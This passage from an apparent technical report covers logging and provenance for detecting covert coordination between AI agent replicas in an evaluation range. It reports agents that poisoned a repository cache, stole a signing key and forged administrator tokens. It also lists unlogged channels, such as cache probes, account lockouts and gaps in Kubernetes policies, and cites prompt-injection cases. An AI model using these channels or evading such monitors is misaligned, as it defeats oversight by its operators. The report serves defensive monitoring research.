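Copies of the file system can supply some of the missing content. Houssel and colleagues describe a system that takes periodic snapshots and infers what happened from the differences between them. This adds little overhead, but it misses anything that exists only between two snapshots, and it does not show who read a file.

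The operators could also replace the shared volume with a file server that the replicas reach over the network. A replica's changes would then have to reach the server before other machines could read them, so the server's log or a packet capture could record the content. The replica's machine might combine several changes into one transfer, but no other replica could have seen the versions in between. This seems a better design for studying communication than a volume that several containers can map directly.

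### Contents that event records leave out

Most host recorders omit the data in reads and writes because a program that copies a one-gigabyte file would otherwise add at least a gigabyte to the log. But without the data, an analyst knows only that replica 4 wrote 36 bytes to `notes.txt` and replica 9 later read 36 bytes from it.

If the note's file still exists after the run and the log records no later change, the file contains the text that replica 9 read. Otherwise the analyst needs a copy from the time of the read, such as one made through fanotify. The transcript may also contain the text if the replica displayed the note with a tool. For data that replicas exchange through a service, the service's log or a decrypted packet capture can supply the content.

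### Kernel interfaces that the tracer does not cover

The kernel's security checks do not cover every route information can take. Houssel and colleagues cite an analysis of Linux 4.3 in which Georget and colleagues traced all the paths through the kernel's system calls and found that some checks were missing. These gaps affected some transfers through pipes, which connect one program's output to another's input, and repeated messages on network connections. Kernel developers have since added some of the missing checks.

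System-call tracers avoid those gaps if they trace the right calls, but none of the provenance systems that Houssel and colleagues reviewed had tested whether its set of calls was complete. A kernel upgrade can also add new calls or change the internal functions a tracer attaches to, so it is sensible to keep one kernel version for the whole run and check the tracer against it beforehand.

When information leaves the machine, other layers can record what the host tracer misses. Packet capture, for example, records messages on network connections, but not data sent through a pipe between two programs on one machine. This gap does not matter much for a study of coordination if both programs belong to the same replica. If containers can exchange data through such a route, the best solution is to close it or to trace it at both the system calls and the security checks.

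### A kernel that is no longer trustworthy

All host records depend on the kernel reporting events correctly. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) points out that once an attacker compromises the operating system, the logs still on that machine can no longer be trusted. New records may also be false or missing, even if the machine sends them to a separate collector.

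From that moment, an analyst should rely on records from outside the machine. Captures at the virtual switch show what the machine sent and received, service logs show what it requested, and the hypervisor can provide some evidence of what happened inside. Records that had already reached the collector are still usable, so the main task is working out when the compromise began.

The damage depends on the type of sandbox. If replica 4 takes over the kernel of its own virtual machine, the other 19 machines still produce reliable records. If it escapes from a container and takes over the host's kernel, the analyst loses the host records of all ten replicas on that host.

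### Tracing containers from the host

When one tracer in the host's kernel records all the containers, each record has to show which container it came from. Linux puts each container's processes in a control group, and an eBPF program can add the group's number to every event. The orchestrator has to save which group belonged to which replica, because the numbers can't be matched to replicas once the containers are gone. The Linux audit system doesn't record which container an event came from, but researchers have written software that sorts its events by container afterwards.

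Some eBPF programs can also attach to a single control group. To measure the benefit, Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and compared three ways to keep records from only one. With a workload of process starts, attaching the program to that container's control group increased processor time by 0.45%. Running the program for both containers but ignoring the second increased processor time by 0.85%, and recording both and discarding half the events later increased it by 1.66%.

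A range that needs records from every replica gains less from this, but it could use a separate attachment to give each container its own rules. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* presents saBPF, a system that lets containers on one host have different audit policies. Earlier systems of its kind applied one policy to the whole host. With saBPF, a team could, for instance, record every file access by the replicas but only process starts on the decoys.

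Rented container services are more restrictive because the customer can't access the host. Houssel and colleagues note that the only method left may be ptrace, a debugging interface. Ptrace is slow because it stops the program at every system call, and each process can have only one such tracer at a time.

### Recording inside virtual machines

Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so the original illustrative range would need 20 sensors for the replicas and three more for the services. Each sensor has full access to its machine's processes and files, but the replica may become an administrator on that machine.

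The alternative is virtual machine introspection, in which software outside the machine examines its memory. To find the running processes, for example, the software needs the layout of the process list for that version of the kernel. If it reads the memory once a second, it can miss a program that starts and finishes between reads. Introspection can reveal a hidden process or a change to the kernel, but it is a poor way to get a complete list of file reads.

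Introspection also takes resources. Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues say in *BlueGuard* that existing introspection systems either compete with the virtual machines for processor time or perform poorly. Their system runs on a data processing unit, a processor physically isolated from the main one, and can also inspect the hypervisor. For most ranges, it is more practical to use a sensor in each virtual machine for the main record, and introspection to check whether the sensor and the kernel are still intact.

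Neither host audit logs nor process and file tracing identifies which replica caused an action on a shared service. A sensor in the repository's virtual machine would record each file the repository opened, but it would always list the repository as the process that opened it. If replicas 4 and 17 sent requests at about the same time, the host log could show two file accesses by the repository without showing which replica requested which file.

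## What must the shared services log for themselves?

The repository's own log can fill this gap, because the repository checks the account behind each request before it opens any file. It can also record what the request meant. Suppose replica 17 asks for the latest version of a package called `parser`. The repository then does the following:

1. It checks the credential and finds the account.
2. It works out which stored file is the latest version.
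3. If it has no copy of that file, it fetches one from the archive and keeps it.
4. It sends replica 17 the file or an error.

If replica 4 then uploads a newer version and replica 17 repeats its request, the repository sends a different file, but a log of requests alone would contain two matching lines. To show that replica 17 received something from replica 4, the log has to identify the file that the repository sent, preferably by its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Two different files almost never have the same checksum.

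The log should also show whether the file was already in the cache, because a replica may be able to tell from the speed of the reply.

### Five logs in one package repository

Artifactory, the repository that OpenAI used, splits this information across several logs. JFrog's *Log Files Location and Naming* describes a log of incoming requests and another of requests that Artifactory sends to other repositories. JFrog's *Access Log* covers actions such as downloads, searches and property changes, and its *Audit Trail Log* covers changes to accounts and permissions. Its *Artifactory Traffic v1/v2 Log Analysis* describes traffic logs that administrators have to turn on.

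| Log | What it records | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Request log | Account, address, method, path, result code, sizes, duration | File contents, and whether the file was cached |
| Access log | Account, address, path, type of action, and whether Artifactory allowed it | Sizes, and the text of a property |
| Outbound log | Requests that Artifactory sent to other repositories | Requests that it answered from its own storage |
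| Traffic log, version 1 | Address, path, bytes transferred | Account |
| Audit trail log | Changes to users, groups, permissions and tokens | Reads |

A trace ID links the entries that belong to one request. If replica 17's download has a matching entry in the outbound log, Artifactory contacted the archive; if not, the file probably came from the cache. But JFrog's sample outbound entry is a HEAD request, which retrieves information about a file without downloading it. Artifactory might send one to check that its cached copy is current, so the analyst also has to look at the type of outbound request.

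The order of entries in the request log can also mislead, because the log records when each request finished. Suppose replica 17 starts a slow directory listing at 10:00:00 and receives it at 10:00:30, while replica 4 creates a directory at 10:00:10. The log would put the new directory first, even if the listing did not include it. Subtracting the listing's duration from its logged time gives its start time, which shows that the two requests overlapped.

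None of these logs has a field for the names that a listing returned. The operators need a decrypted packet capture or a recorder in front of the repository to get those names. They also need to keep old log files. JFrog's *How to get the download history of a given package* explains how to search the logs for everyone who downloaded a package, and notes that the active files hold only part of the history and the archived files hold the rest.

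### What the other services need to log

For every service, a log entry needs the replica, the time, the type of request and the outcome. Most services need some further fields as well:

| Service | State that replicas could share | Further fields |
|---|---|---|
| Package repository | Packages, directory names, properties, cached copies | Path, checksum, property text, whether the copy was cached |
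| Name server | Cached answers, and any names that replicas can register | Name, answer, remaining lifetime |
| Web cache | Cached pages | Full address, cache key, whether the page was cached |
| Database | Rows, table names, locks, counters | Full statement with its values, rows returned |
| Code host | Files, branch names, commit messages, comments | Old and new version of each branch, versions sent to each reader |
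| Object store | Files, their names and labels | Container name, file name, version, labels |
| Message queue | Waiting messages, length of the queue | Message number and text, each delivery and deletion |
| Identity service | Account and group names, locked accounts | Account or group that the request changed or looked up |
| Orchestrator | Job names, settings, status fields | Text of the request and the reply |

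Name servers often do not log lookups unless somebody turns logging on. BIND, a common name server program, can log each name looked up and the address the request came from, but this log does not include the answer. Lookups in the illustrative range are unencrypted, so packet capture already records both the requests and the answers. The name server's log therefore matters less there than the repository's.

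Squid, a common web cache, logs whether each page came from the cache, but by default it removes everything after a question mark from the logged address. Replica 4 could request a page with `?answer=7` at the end, and replica 17 could then request the same page with each of the ten digits and see which reply came from the cache. If the cache stores such pages, replica 4 has passed a digit to replica 17, but the log contains only up to eleven requests for what looks like the same page. The setting `strip_query_terms off` keeps the full address in the log.

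The database PostgreSQL logs no ordinary statements by default. With `log_statement = all`, it logs the text of every statement, including reads, but operators also have to add the account and address to the start of each line. The log still lacks the rows a query returned. An analyst could rerun the query on a copy of the database from the same moment, although this may be difficult if other replicas were changing the database. A replica can also learn about the others from its own writes. If the database numbers new rows automatically, a replica that adds row 105 and then row 108 learns that something else probably used 106 and 107.

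A code host stores software projects and their earlier versions, usually with the program Git. When replica 17 fetches a project over the web, the web server's log shows the project but not which branches or versions the replica received. Replica 4 could then replace a branch that replica 17 had read, and Git might later delete the old version in a routine clean-up. The operators can attach a script, called a hook, that saves the old and new version numbers at every upload. They should also turn off the clean-up during the run.

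### Object stores and message queues

An object store keeps files in named containers. Ceph, an open-source storage system, logs operations only if administrators set `rgw_enable_ops_log`. The object store RustFS also leaves audit delivery off by default, according to *Audit Targets*. RustFS audit records can include paths, selected headers and identities. MinIO, another object store, can send audit events to one or more outside addresses using the settings in *Webhook Audit Logs*, which suits a range with a separate collector.

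Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers two kinds of log for its object store. AWS's *Logging data events* describes CloudTrail, an audit service that can record each read and write of a file. It records neither by default, and customers have to add every type of resource they want to cover. They can also limit the log to one bucket or to writes. One of AWS's examples selects only writes, so a range that copied it would have no record of who read a note.

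The other kind is the server access log. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says that most entries arrive within a few hours, that some may be missing or duplicated, and that the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". For the first hour after a customer turns it on, AWS may log only some requests. A range should therefore use CloudTrail as its main record and turn on the server access log well before the run for the extra events it contains.

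Programs pass messages to each other through a message queue. Reading from the queue often changes it, because the queue deletes each message after a program takes it. If replica 17 takes a message before replica 9 looks, replica 9 sees an empty queue and can infer that another replica has already taken the message. The queue therefore has to save each message's text when it arrives and log every delivery. CloudTrail can record activity on AWS's message queues, but again only if the customer selects them.

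### Identity services and orchestrators

An identity service manages accounts and logins, so replicas could leave messages in account names, group names or profile fields. If the service locks an account after five wrong passwords, replica 4 could also signal to replica 17 by locking an account, which replica 17 could discover by trying to log in. Artifactory's audit trail would record a new account or group, but a login attempt belongs in the access log, so the operators need both logs. Matrix Authentication Service's *Request log format* describes a simpler arrangement, in which each line gives the request, the user or program that made it, and its source address.

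Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, stores job descriptions, settings and status messages, any of which could contain a note. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that it logs no events unless administrators supply a policy file. The policy gives each request one of four levels:

- "None" records nothing.
- "Metadata" records who made the request, when, and which object it concerned.
- "Request" adds the text that the user sent.
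- "RequestResponse" adds the reply, and is the only level that shows what a replica read.

The sample policy in the documentation is a poor choice for a range. It ignores every request for a settings object named `controller-leader`, so replicas with access to that object could exchange notes there without leaving a log entry. It records requests for most other settings at the Metadata level, so the log omits their text.

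Kubernetes can also lose events on the way to an outside collector. By default, it sends an average of at most 4,000 events per second, in 10 batches of up to 400. If events keep arriving faster than this, its buffer of 10,000 fills up and it drops the rest. The `blocking-strict` mode avoids the buffer and rejects a request if Kubernetes cannot log its arrival. The sample policy doesn't log arrivals, so operators who copied it would presumably lose this protection.

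Hosted versions of Kubernetes can sort the same events into logs differently. Google Cloud's *Audit policy* sends most changes to one log and reads to another, but it puts updates to an object's status in the log of reads. An analyst who looked for notes only in the log of changes would miss any in the status fields.

### Why names, failed requests and cache keys matter

Default logging settings often suit companies that want to know who used or damaged their data. Those companies have little use for a log entry about an empty directory or a missing bucket, but replicas could use either one to pass all or part of a message to each other.

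In Ceph, for example, failed requests can go unlogged. Its documentation describes the operations log as covering successful operations, and logging requests for buckets that do not exist requires a further setting, `rgw_log_nonexistent_bucket`. Without it, a replica could learn something from a bucket's absence, and the log would have no record of the request.

CloudTrail has a similar gap. According to AWS's comparison of the two logs, the server access log records failed logins and the automatic deletion of files that reach a set age, but CloudTrail records neither. Such a deletion may happen without a request from any replica, yet every replica that lists the bucket can see the result.

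Cache keys matter because a cache does not always store a reply under the address it came from. It stores the reply under a label, the key, and returns the same copy to any later request with that key. OpenAI describes an agent that exploited this in July 2026 by sending Artifactory a crafted request that it interpreted in two ways. Artifactory fetched a container image, the packaged files used to start a container, from an account that the agents controlled, but stored it under the name of a trusted image. Any workload that asked for the trusted image could then have received the agents' version, although OpenAI found no evidence that one did. A log of names alone would have shown an ordinary request. The log would have needed the cache key, the outside address and the checksum of what the cache stored to reveal the substitution.

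### The identity problem

These fields are of limited use unless the log identifies each replica. If all 20 replicas share one account, as many of OpenAI's workloads did until early July, the repository's log lists that account as both the author and the reader of every note.

The simplest remedy is for the orchestrator to give each of the 20 replicas its own account at the start of the run and save a list of which replica received which. On AWS, replicas might be able to share an account if each has its own login session, since AWS says CloudTrail records session details with the user and role. The operators also have to turn off anonymous access. After OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, agents could still read parts of the repository's cache without logging in, and Artifactory lists everyone who does this as "anonymous".

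Replicas can copy credentials, however. If replica 4 posted its password in a shared directory and replica 17 used it, the log would record replica 17's requests as replica 4's. Agents can also forge credentials. OpenAI found that agents had stolen the key that Artifactory uses to sign access tokens and used it to make administrator tokens that Artifactory accepted. An agent with that key could probably also have made a token in another user's name.

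The operators can give each replica's virtual machine a fixed network address and have the virtual switch block packets from it with any other source address. A replica that uses another replica's password still sends its requests from its own address. If the log shows replica 4's account in use at replica 17's address, that is good evidence that the two have exchanged a credential.

A proxy can hide the original address from the service, though, and containers on one host often share the host's address when they contact other machines. The Launchpad bug report *centralized logging is missing due to rgw_enable_ops_log* describes a Ceph installation that logged every request as coming from 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses for itself. The solution was to have Ceph take the original address from a header that the proxy adds. But a replica can write such a header too, and Ceph's documentation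 warns that users can forge similar headers if there is no trusted proxy in front of the service. The proxy should therefore delete any copy that arrives from a replica before adding its own.

**A proxy that adds a signed identity.** The proxy in this arrangement identifies each replica by the network connection that the request arrived on. It then does the following:

1. It deletes any identity header that the replica has sent.
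2. It writes a new header with the replica's number, the time, and the method and path of the request.
3. It signs this header with a key that no replica can read.
4. The service checks the signature and adds the replica's number to its log.

The signature covers the path and the time so nobody can reuse the header for a different request or much later. Many commercial services cannot check such a signature without extra software. For these services, the proxy can attach a separate password for each replica. The replica never receives this password, so it cannot pass it on.

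The illustrative range should use separate accounts and separate addresses, because both take little effort to set up and each can be checked against the other. A proxy makes more sense if the operators already need one to record encrypted requests. None of the three methods shows on whose behalf a replica acted. If replica 17 asks replica 4 to upload a file for it, the upload will be correctly logged under replica 4, and the operators will have to find evidence of the request in the traffic between the two replicas or in their transcripts.

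### Snapshots as a check on the logs

A snapshot is a copy of a service's state at one moment. A snapshot of the repository would contain every path, property, permission and checksum, with or without the files themselves. The operators can compare two snapshots to list everything that appeared, disappeared or changed between them. Every difference should match a log entry, and every logged change that wasn't later reversed should appear as a difference.

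Suppose a directory is in the 11:00 snapshot but not the 10:00 one, and the log has no request to create it. The log may have lost an entry, the service may have created the directory itself, or somebody may have written to the disk directly. Comparing the snapshots with the log can't show which of these happened, but it does show that the log is incomplete, which the log alone could not.

Like snapshots of a file system, snapshots of a service miss reads and anything that exists only between two snapshots. If a note exists for *d* minutes and the operators take a snapshot every *T* minutes, the chance of capturing the note is *d*/*T*, as long as *d* is less than *T* and the timing is random. With hourly snapshots, a note that exists for six minutes has a 10% chance of being captured. Taking a snapshot every five minutes would always capture it, but the 72-hour run would need 864 snapshots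 instead of 72. A replica that knew the schedule could also post a note just after one snapshot and delete it before the next.

Snapshots also often do not identify who made a change, and they miss any change that was reversed before the next snapshot. METR had only one late copy of the message board. A series of snapshots from July 8 onwards would have shown whether any message had disappeared between two of them.

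A slow snapshot can also be misleading. If the operators take ten minutes to copy the repository's directories one by one, and a replica moves a file in that time, the file may appear in the copy twice or not at all. Requests for a full listing also add entries to the log and may change details that replicas can see, such as a file's download count. Both problems are smaller if the hypervisor copies the virtual machine's whole disk at one instant. A database or repository should first save to disk any recent changes it holds only in memory.

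### When an agent controls the service

A service writes its own log, so an agent that takes over the service can control what is logged from then on, and doing so does not always take much skill. According to JFrog, several Artifactory components apply changes to their logging settings within seconds, without a restart. An agent that could edit those settings might turn the request log off, read or change some files, and turn it on again. The gap would look like a quiet period. Snapshots could reveal a change that remained, but they would not show that a file had been read.

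The operators should therefore also record requests in front of the service, on a machine that does not trust the service or share its accounts. The recorder can be the same proxy that adds the replicas' identities. It should save each request and reply in full, because the service's own logs usually leave out the contents. The network rules should block every other route from the replicas to the service, or an agent could bypass the recorder.

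To compare the two records, an analyst must match their entries. JFrog's *How to correlate Artifactory and Nginx Logs* shows how to do this with nginx, a web server that can also act as a proxy. From version 7.79, Artifactory can add its trace ID to each reply, and nginx can write that ID in its log. The usual nginx log contains the request line, result and size but not the contents, so a range would need additional software to record those. Having the proxy give each request its own number is also safer, because an agent that controls Artifactory could send back false trace IDs or none.

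If the proxy recorded 500 requests in an hour and the service logged only 480, the analyst knows which 20 to examine. A fault may have caused the gap, but it may also be the first sign that an agent has taken over the service. From that point, the proxy's record is the better evidence of what replicas sent and received. For what an agent's code did inside the service, the analyst has to use the snapshots and any host records that are still reliable.

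## How are records joined to show which replica wrote and which one read?

Suppose that at 10:00 replica 4 creates an empty directory called `grader-checks-name-only` under `/tools` in the illustrative range's repository, and at 10:40 replica 17 lists `/tools`. To show that the name passed from one replica to the other, an analyst has to join the two requests into a write–read pair. This means finding both requests, tracing each one to a replica, and checking that replica 17's listing contained the name.

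### One exchange in ten records

Suppose also that the connections are encrypted and that the operators have put a recording proxy in front of the repository. Each request then leaves five records:

| Record | Replica 4's write | Replica 17's read | Key to the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Tool call 212 runs `post.py` | Tool call 87 runs `curl`, and the output includes the name | Machine, process number, start time |
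| Host log | Process 3310 connects to the proxy from port 51514 | Process 2207 connects to the proxy from port 40822 | Addresses, ports, time |
| Packet capture | Encrypted connection from replica 4's address, port 51514 | Encrypted connection from replica 17's address, port 40822 | Addresses, ports, time |
| Proxy log | Request 9041 creates the directory | Request 9765 lists `/tools`, and the reply has 130 names | Request number |
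| Repository log | Replica 4's account creates the directory | Replica 17's account lists `/tools` | |

The framework sends commands from another machine, so its transcript may lack the process number. The program that starts commands inside the sandbox can report the number back. Different machines use the same process numbers, and a machine can reuse a number after a process ends, so the key includes the machine and the start time. *eMicro* (Putra, Bajaber and colleagues, 2026) combines process numbers with container numbers to avoid the same confusion.

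Host logs and packet captures are easy to join if the host log includes new connections. According to *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026), one kernel event for a connection gives both addresses and ports, the process ID and a timestamp in nanoseconds. This event occurs once per connection, but a program can send many requests over one connection, so the proxy has to save the client's port and give each request its own number.

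To join the write to the read, the analyst looks for the new directory's path among the names the proxy returned to replica 17. If the reply wasn't saved, the analyst can only infer from earlier changes that the listing should have included the name.

A path alone can be misleading if the object at that path changes. If replica 9 had deleted the directory at 10:20 and created it again at 10:30, replica 17 would have seen replica 9's directory. *vCause* (2026) describes graphs that avoid this problem by adding a new version of a file or process each time its state changes. An analyst can do the same for repository paths and link each read to the version that existed at the time.

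### Clocks that disagree

A machine can estimate how far its clock differs from a time server's by exchanging two messages with it. The machine sends a request at time *t*₁ on its own clock. The server receives it at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃ on the server's clock, and the reply arrives at *t*₄ on the machine's clock. The server is ahead by about

((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2

This assumes the two messages take equally long. If they don't, the error is at most half their total travel time. That total is (*t*₄ − *t*₁) − (*t*₃ − *t*₂). For example, if the four times are 0, 2,003, 2,004 and 5 milliseconds, the server is ahead by 2,001 milliseconds, give or take 2.

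The operators should measure the clock differences every few minutes, not just at the start, and keep the results. A clock that runs 20 parts per million too fast gains about five seconds over the 72-hour run, and a replica with administrator rights can reset its machine's clock. The collector should also add the arrival time from its own clock to every record, which at least reveals a large jump.

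The order of the write and the read through `/tools` can be determined without relying on the replicas' clocks, because both requests passed through one proxy. If the proxy had answered replica 4 before it received replica 17's request, the write came first. If the requests overlapped, the reply to replica 17 shows the order, because a listing that contains the new name must have been made after the change.

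Timestamps from different machines are harder to compare because their clocks may disagree. If the proxy's and database's clocks may differ by up to 5 milliseconds, an analyst can order two events a minute apart but should mark the order as unknown if they are 3 milliseconds apart. Sometimes another record shows the order. For example, if replica 17 listed `/tools` and then changed a database row, its own host log contains both connections, in order, on one clock.

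### Request numbers and content hashes

A request number joins the records of one request, so it cannot link replica 4's write to replica 17's read, which is a separate request. Software for tracing requests across services passes an identifier from program to program, but *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the identifier doesn't automatically pass through a file to an unrelated program that reads the file later.

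For files, the analyst can match the checksum of one replica's upload to the checksum of another's download, even if somebody has renamed the file. But if two replicas upload identical files independently, the checksum won't show whose copy a third replica downloaded, so the analyst will also need the path and version.

A file's checksum changes if even one byte changes, so compressing the file or splitting it breaks the match. The agents in OpenAI's repository did both. METR matched split messages using identifiers extracted from the messages, such as the names agents had given them. In a range, it would be better to rebuild the files and calculate checksums for both the complete files and the pieces.

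### How METR reconstructed missing times

METR estimated the missing action times from moments when an agent saw a clock, for instance when it ran the `date` command or received a web reply with a fresh date. METR used these moments as fixed points and assumed that every transcript entry between them took equally long. If an agent saw 10:00 and then 10:20, with 40 entries in between, METR would place the tenth entry at 10:05. If the first entry was a command that took 15 minutes, that estimate would be at least ten minutes too early.

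METR continued the pattern before the first fixed point and after the last only if at least four nearby times fitted a straight line well. Otherwise it used the transcript's approximate start or end time.

To test the method, METR removed known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 estimates, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together, and the test could only use those with others nearby.

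The 20 exact times from OpenAI provided an independent check. Ten were for actions where METR had found a clock reading, and these readings were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten were for actions between clock readings, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of the exact times. Twenty actions are too few to find rare large errors, and METR still expects some estimates to be off by hours.

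A timing error of a few minutes would not matter for an exchange that took 40 minutes. But it would make the order of messages uncertain if an agent replied within seconds, which agents can easily do.

### Matching messages without a request log

METR also had to identify writers and readers without a complete request log. In a random sample of 100 messages, one of its analysis agents traced 93 to the exact tool calls that wrote them. It linked six more to an agent or an agent's script without finding the specific action, and could not trace the last one.

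METR had GPT-5.6 Sol choose the five most important writes and ten most important reads in each context window, the text that a model can process at once. This produced about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, far more than METR found in the copy of the board. METR thinks many of the extra messages were failed posts, for example ones that were too long. It also estimates that 2–10% of the time it failed to match a read to its write and so counted the message twice.

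A proxy log would have avoided most of these errors, since it shows which requests failed and which path each one used.

### AgentSight: linking a model's replies to system actions

AgentSight, the tool by Zheng and colleagues, joins records within one agent's activity. It uses three kinds of evidence to link the model's decrypted replies to the kernel's records of processes, files and connections:

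- process ancestry, which connects a program to the agent through the programs that started it;
- time, because an action that follows a reply within a window of 100–500 milliseconds probably results from it;
- matching arguments, such as a file name that appears in both the reply and a later system call.

A second language model then checks the combined trace for anything suspicious. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions made a coding agent send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model detected the attack.

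Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows an agent by running Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with the tool and three times without. With AgentSight, Claude Code took 3.4% longer to study a code repository, 4.9% longer to write scripts and 0.4% longer to compile the repository. These figures are rough, because run times vary anyway when a model is involved and three runs are too few to average that out.

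AgentSight combined related events, leaving 3,153 for the six agents that competed for file locks. These events also showed agents waiting for each other's work. Zheng and colleagues concluded that clearer roles could save time and tokens. They do not report how many of AgentSight's links were correct.

In the illustrative range, AgentSight could help explain replica 4's write and replica 17's read separately, but it could not link them. The two replicas share no process ancestry, and the read came 40 minutes after the write, while AgentSight's longest window is half a second. The range's agent framework also runs outside the sandboxes, so the model's replies never pass through the machines where the commands run. AgentSight is better suited to ranges like AgentCyberRange, where the whole agent program runs inside the container.

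### Labels that stay with a file

In the container version of the range, replica 4 might write `notes.txt` in hour 10 and replica 9 might read it in hour 31. A label attached to the file can connect the two events, no matter how far apart they are.

AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, numbers each new and independent prompt to the model and labels the program that sent the prompt with that number. Any program it starts inherits the label. When a labelled program writes to a file, AgentLoupe attaches the label to the file's inode. A program that later opens the file inherits the label, even if the two programs are otherwise unrelated. AgentLoupe treats sockets, the endpoints of network connections, similarly.

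Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe in two cases. In the first, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run hourly. The script later opened a connection that would give an attacker control of the machine. The system's scheduler started the script, so process ancestry did not lead back to the agent. AgentLoupe traced the connection to the original model interaction through the labelled files, using 165 log entries.

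The second case is closer to an exchange between replicas. An agent in one session wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance. In a later session, a user made an ordinary request, and the agent opened the file and ran the command in it. The label on the file linked the two sessions.

Bao and colleagues also measured AgentSight on their own machine, using similar tasks and five runs of each:

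| Task | AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's cost comes from passing labels on, as its overhead was between −0.1% and 3.1% with this turned off.

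Nobody has measured how often AgentLoupe links unrelated events or misses real connections, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge. Two successful cases don't establish either rate. Some false links probably occur because a program inherits a file's label when it opens the file, even if it reads nothing.

To limit unwanted links, AgentLoupe prevents a label from one session from replacing a label in another, but it records each rejected transfer. If each replica is a session, a range would also need to keep these records, because the rejected transfers are the contacts between replicas that researchers studying coordination want to find.

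Agent-Warden passes a label on only after a successful read of at least one byte. Cui and colleagues tested it with a prepared script that wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program then read. Agent-Warden found the whole chain in all 30 runs with each of its two storage methods on each of two machines, and added 0.2–3.5% to running time. The test shows that its rules work reliably on one known sequence, but not how they would perform on whatever an agent might do.

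Agent-Warden's labels disappear if the machine restarts or if the kernel removes the inode from memory to free space. In a 72-hour run, a note could easily wait long enough for this to happen. The operators could save the labels with the files on disk, which Cui and colleagues suggest as future work. The tool also misses changes made through mapped memory.

Its label only shows whether something has a connection to any monitored agent. To tell 20 replicas apart, the operators would need a set of labels. Let *L*(*p*) be the labels on process *p* and *L*(*f*) the labels on file *f*. The rules then become:

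- when *p* writes to *f*, *L*(*f*) becomes *L*(*f*) ∪ *L*(*p*);
- when *p* reads *f*, *L*(*p*) becomes *L*(*p*) ∪ *L*(*f*).

If replica 4's process writes the note and replica 9's process reads it, the second process ends up with the set {4, 9}.

### Carrying labels across hosts and services

A label in one machine's kernel follows data across the network only if it is included in the packets. Putra and colleagues put the label in a small header on the first packet of a connection, and the receiving machine copies it to the process, thread or smaller unit of work that handles the request. They work in the kernel because adding labels to web requests would mean changing programs written in many languages. The tracing and policy checks added less than 10 microseconds per request.

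Bajaber, Ji and Gao (2026), in *Breaking Ambient Trust*, use a similar method to stop intruders from gaining extra permissions as they move between machines. Their method requires eBPF programs on both the sending and receiving hosts. *Effective Pivot Attack Detection via System and Network Information* (2026) describes a system that labels sockets and processes to find which incoming connection caused an outgoing one. In the illustrative range, this could help match the requests that the repository sends to the archive with the downloads that caused them.

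Packets from a replica to a service hardly need a label to identify the sender, because the virtual switch already enforces a fixed address for each replica. The address is also harder to forge than a label, since a replica that controls its own kernel could probably remove or change a label before the packet left the machine.

Labels are harder to keep while data is stored inside a service. Putra and colleagues extended their system to label files, so it can follow data that one request stores and another retrieves. But a repository may keep thousands of directory names in one database file. Once all 20 replicas had created a directory, that file's label would contain all 20 replica numbers, and any replica that read one name would seem to have read from all of them.

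The label therefore has to be attached to each object, such as a directory name or a database row. The service could save the label in an extra field and return it with each reply. Alternatively, the proxy could keep a table of which replica created each path and look up every name in a listing. An analyst can make the same match by path after the run, so live labels add little for a service with a complete proxy log. They are more useful for shared files, which have no proxy in front of them.

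### Dependency explosion

If a system for joining records treats every possible connection as real, it soon links nearly everything to everything else, a problem security researchers call dependency explosion. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that the resulting graphs can exceed a million links, partly because of simple rules such as linking every process to its parent. *ProGQL* (2025) attributes the problem to methods that rely mainly on the order of events.

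Replica 17's listing contained 130 names. If the replica then took 200 recorded actions, and each might depend on every name, that one listing request would create 26,000 links. Labels also spread quickly. If the 20 replicas take turns reading a shared file and adding a line to it, the last replica ends up with all 20 labels, even if it used only one line.

In Agent-Warden, when a process ends, its parent inherits its label, whether or not the parent used the process's result. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this can create false links, but they accept that risk because it keeps short-lived helper programs connected to the agent.

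Stricter rules remove false links but may also remove real ones. *SherAgent* (2026) describes methods that filter out irrelevant connections or give them less weight, and notes that methods relying on a connected graph stall if a link is missing. For a range, it seems safer to keep every record and filter only during analysis, when an analyst can undo the filtering.

A study of coordination can avoid much of the problem by treating each replica as one unit. It then doesn't matter which of replica 17's processes read the name, and the graph has at most 380 directed connections between replicas, each listing the objects involved. This also solves a problem with kernel labels. When the framework runs outside the sandbox, the output of one command goes to the model, and the model's next command starts a new process. That process isn't a descendant of the one that read the note, so the label would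 not reach it.

The results should keep direct pairs separate from longer chains. If replica 9 reads replica 4's note and later writes one that replica 17 reads, the labels connect replica 4 to replica 17. But replica 9's note may contain nothing from replica 4's, and only comparing the two notes can suggest whether it does.

### From contact to influence and intent

A matched pair shows that replica 17 could have learned what replica 4 had written. Whether the model saw the name depends on what the command displayed. If replica 17 ran a script that saved the listing to a file and printed only the number of entries, the name reached the machine but not the model. The tool output in the transcript usually shows whether the model saw it.

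It is harder to show that the name changed what replica 17 did. METR had a model rate each read from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed its actions. This is a reasonable way to sort thousands of messages, but the rating is a judgment about a transcript. METR also counted a read only if the agent responded to the message in some non-trivial way. Its data is therefore useful for studying influence but not for counting all contacts, because it leaves out messages that agents saw and ignored.

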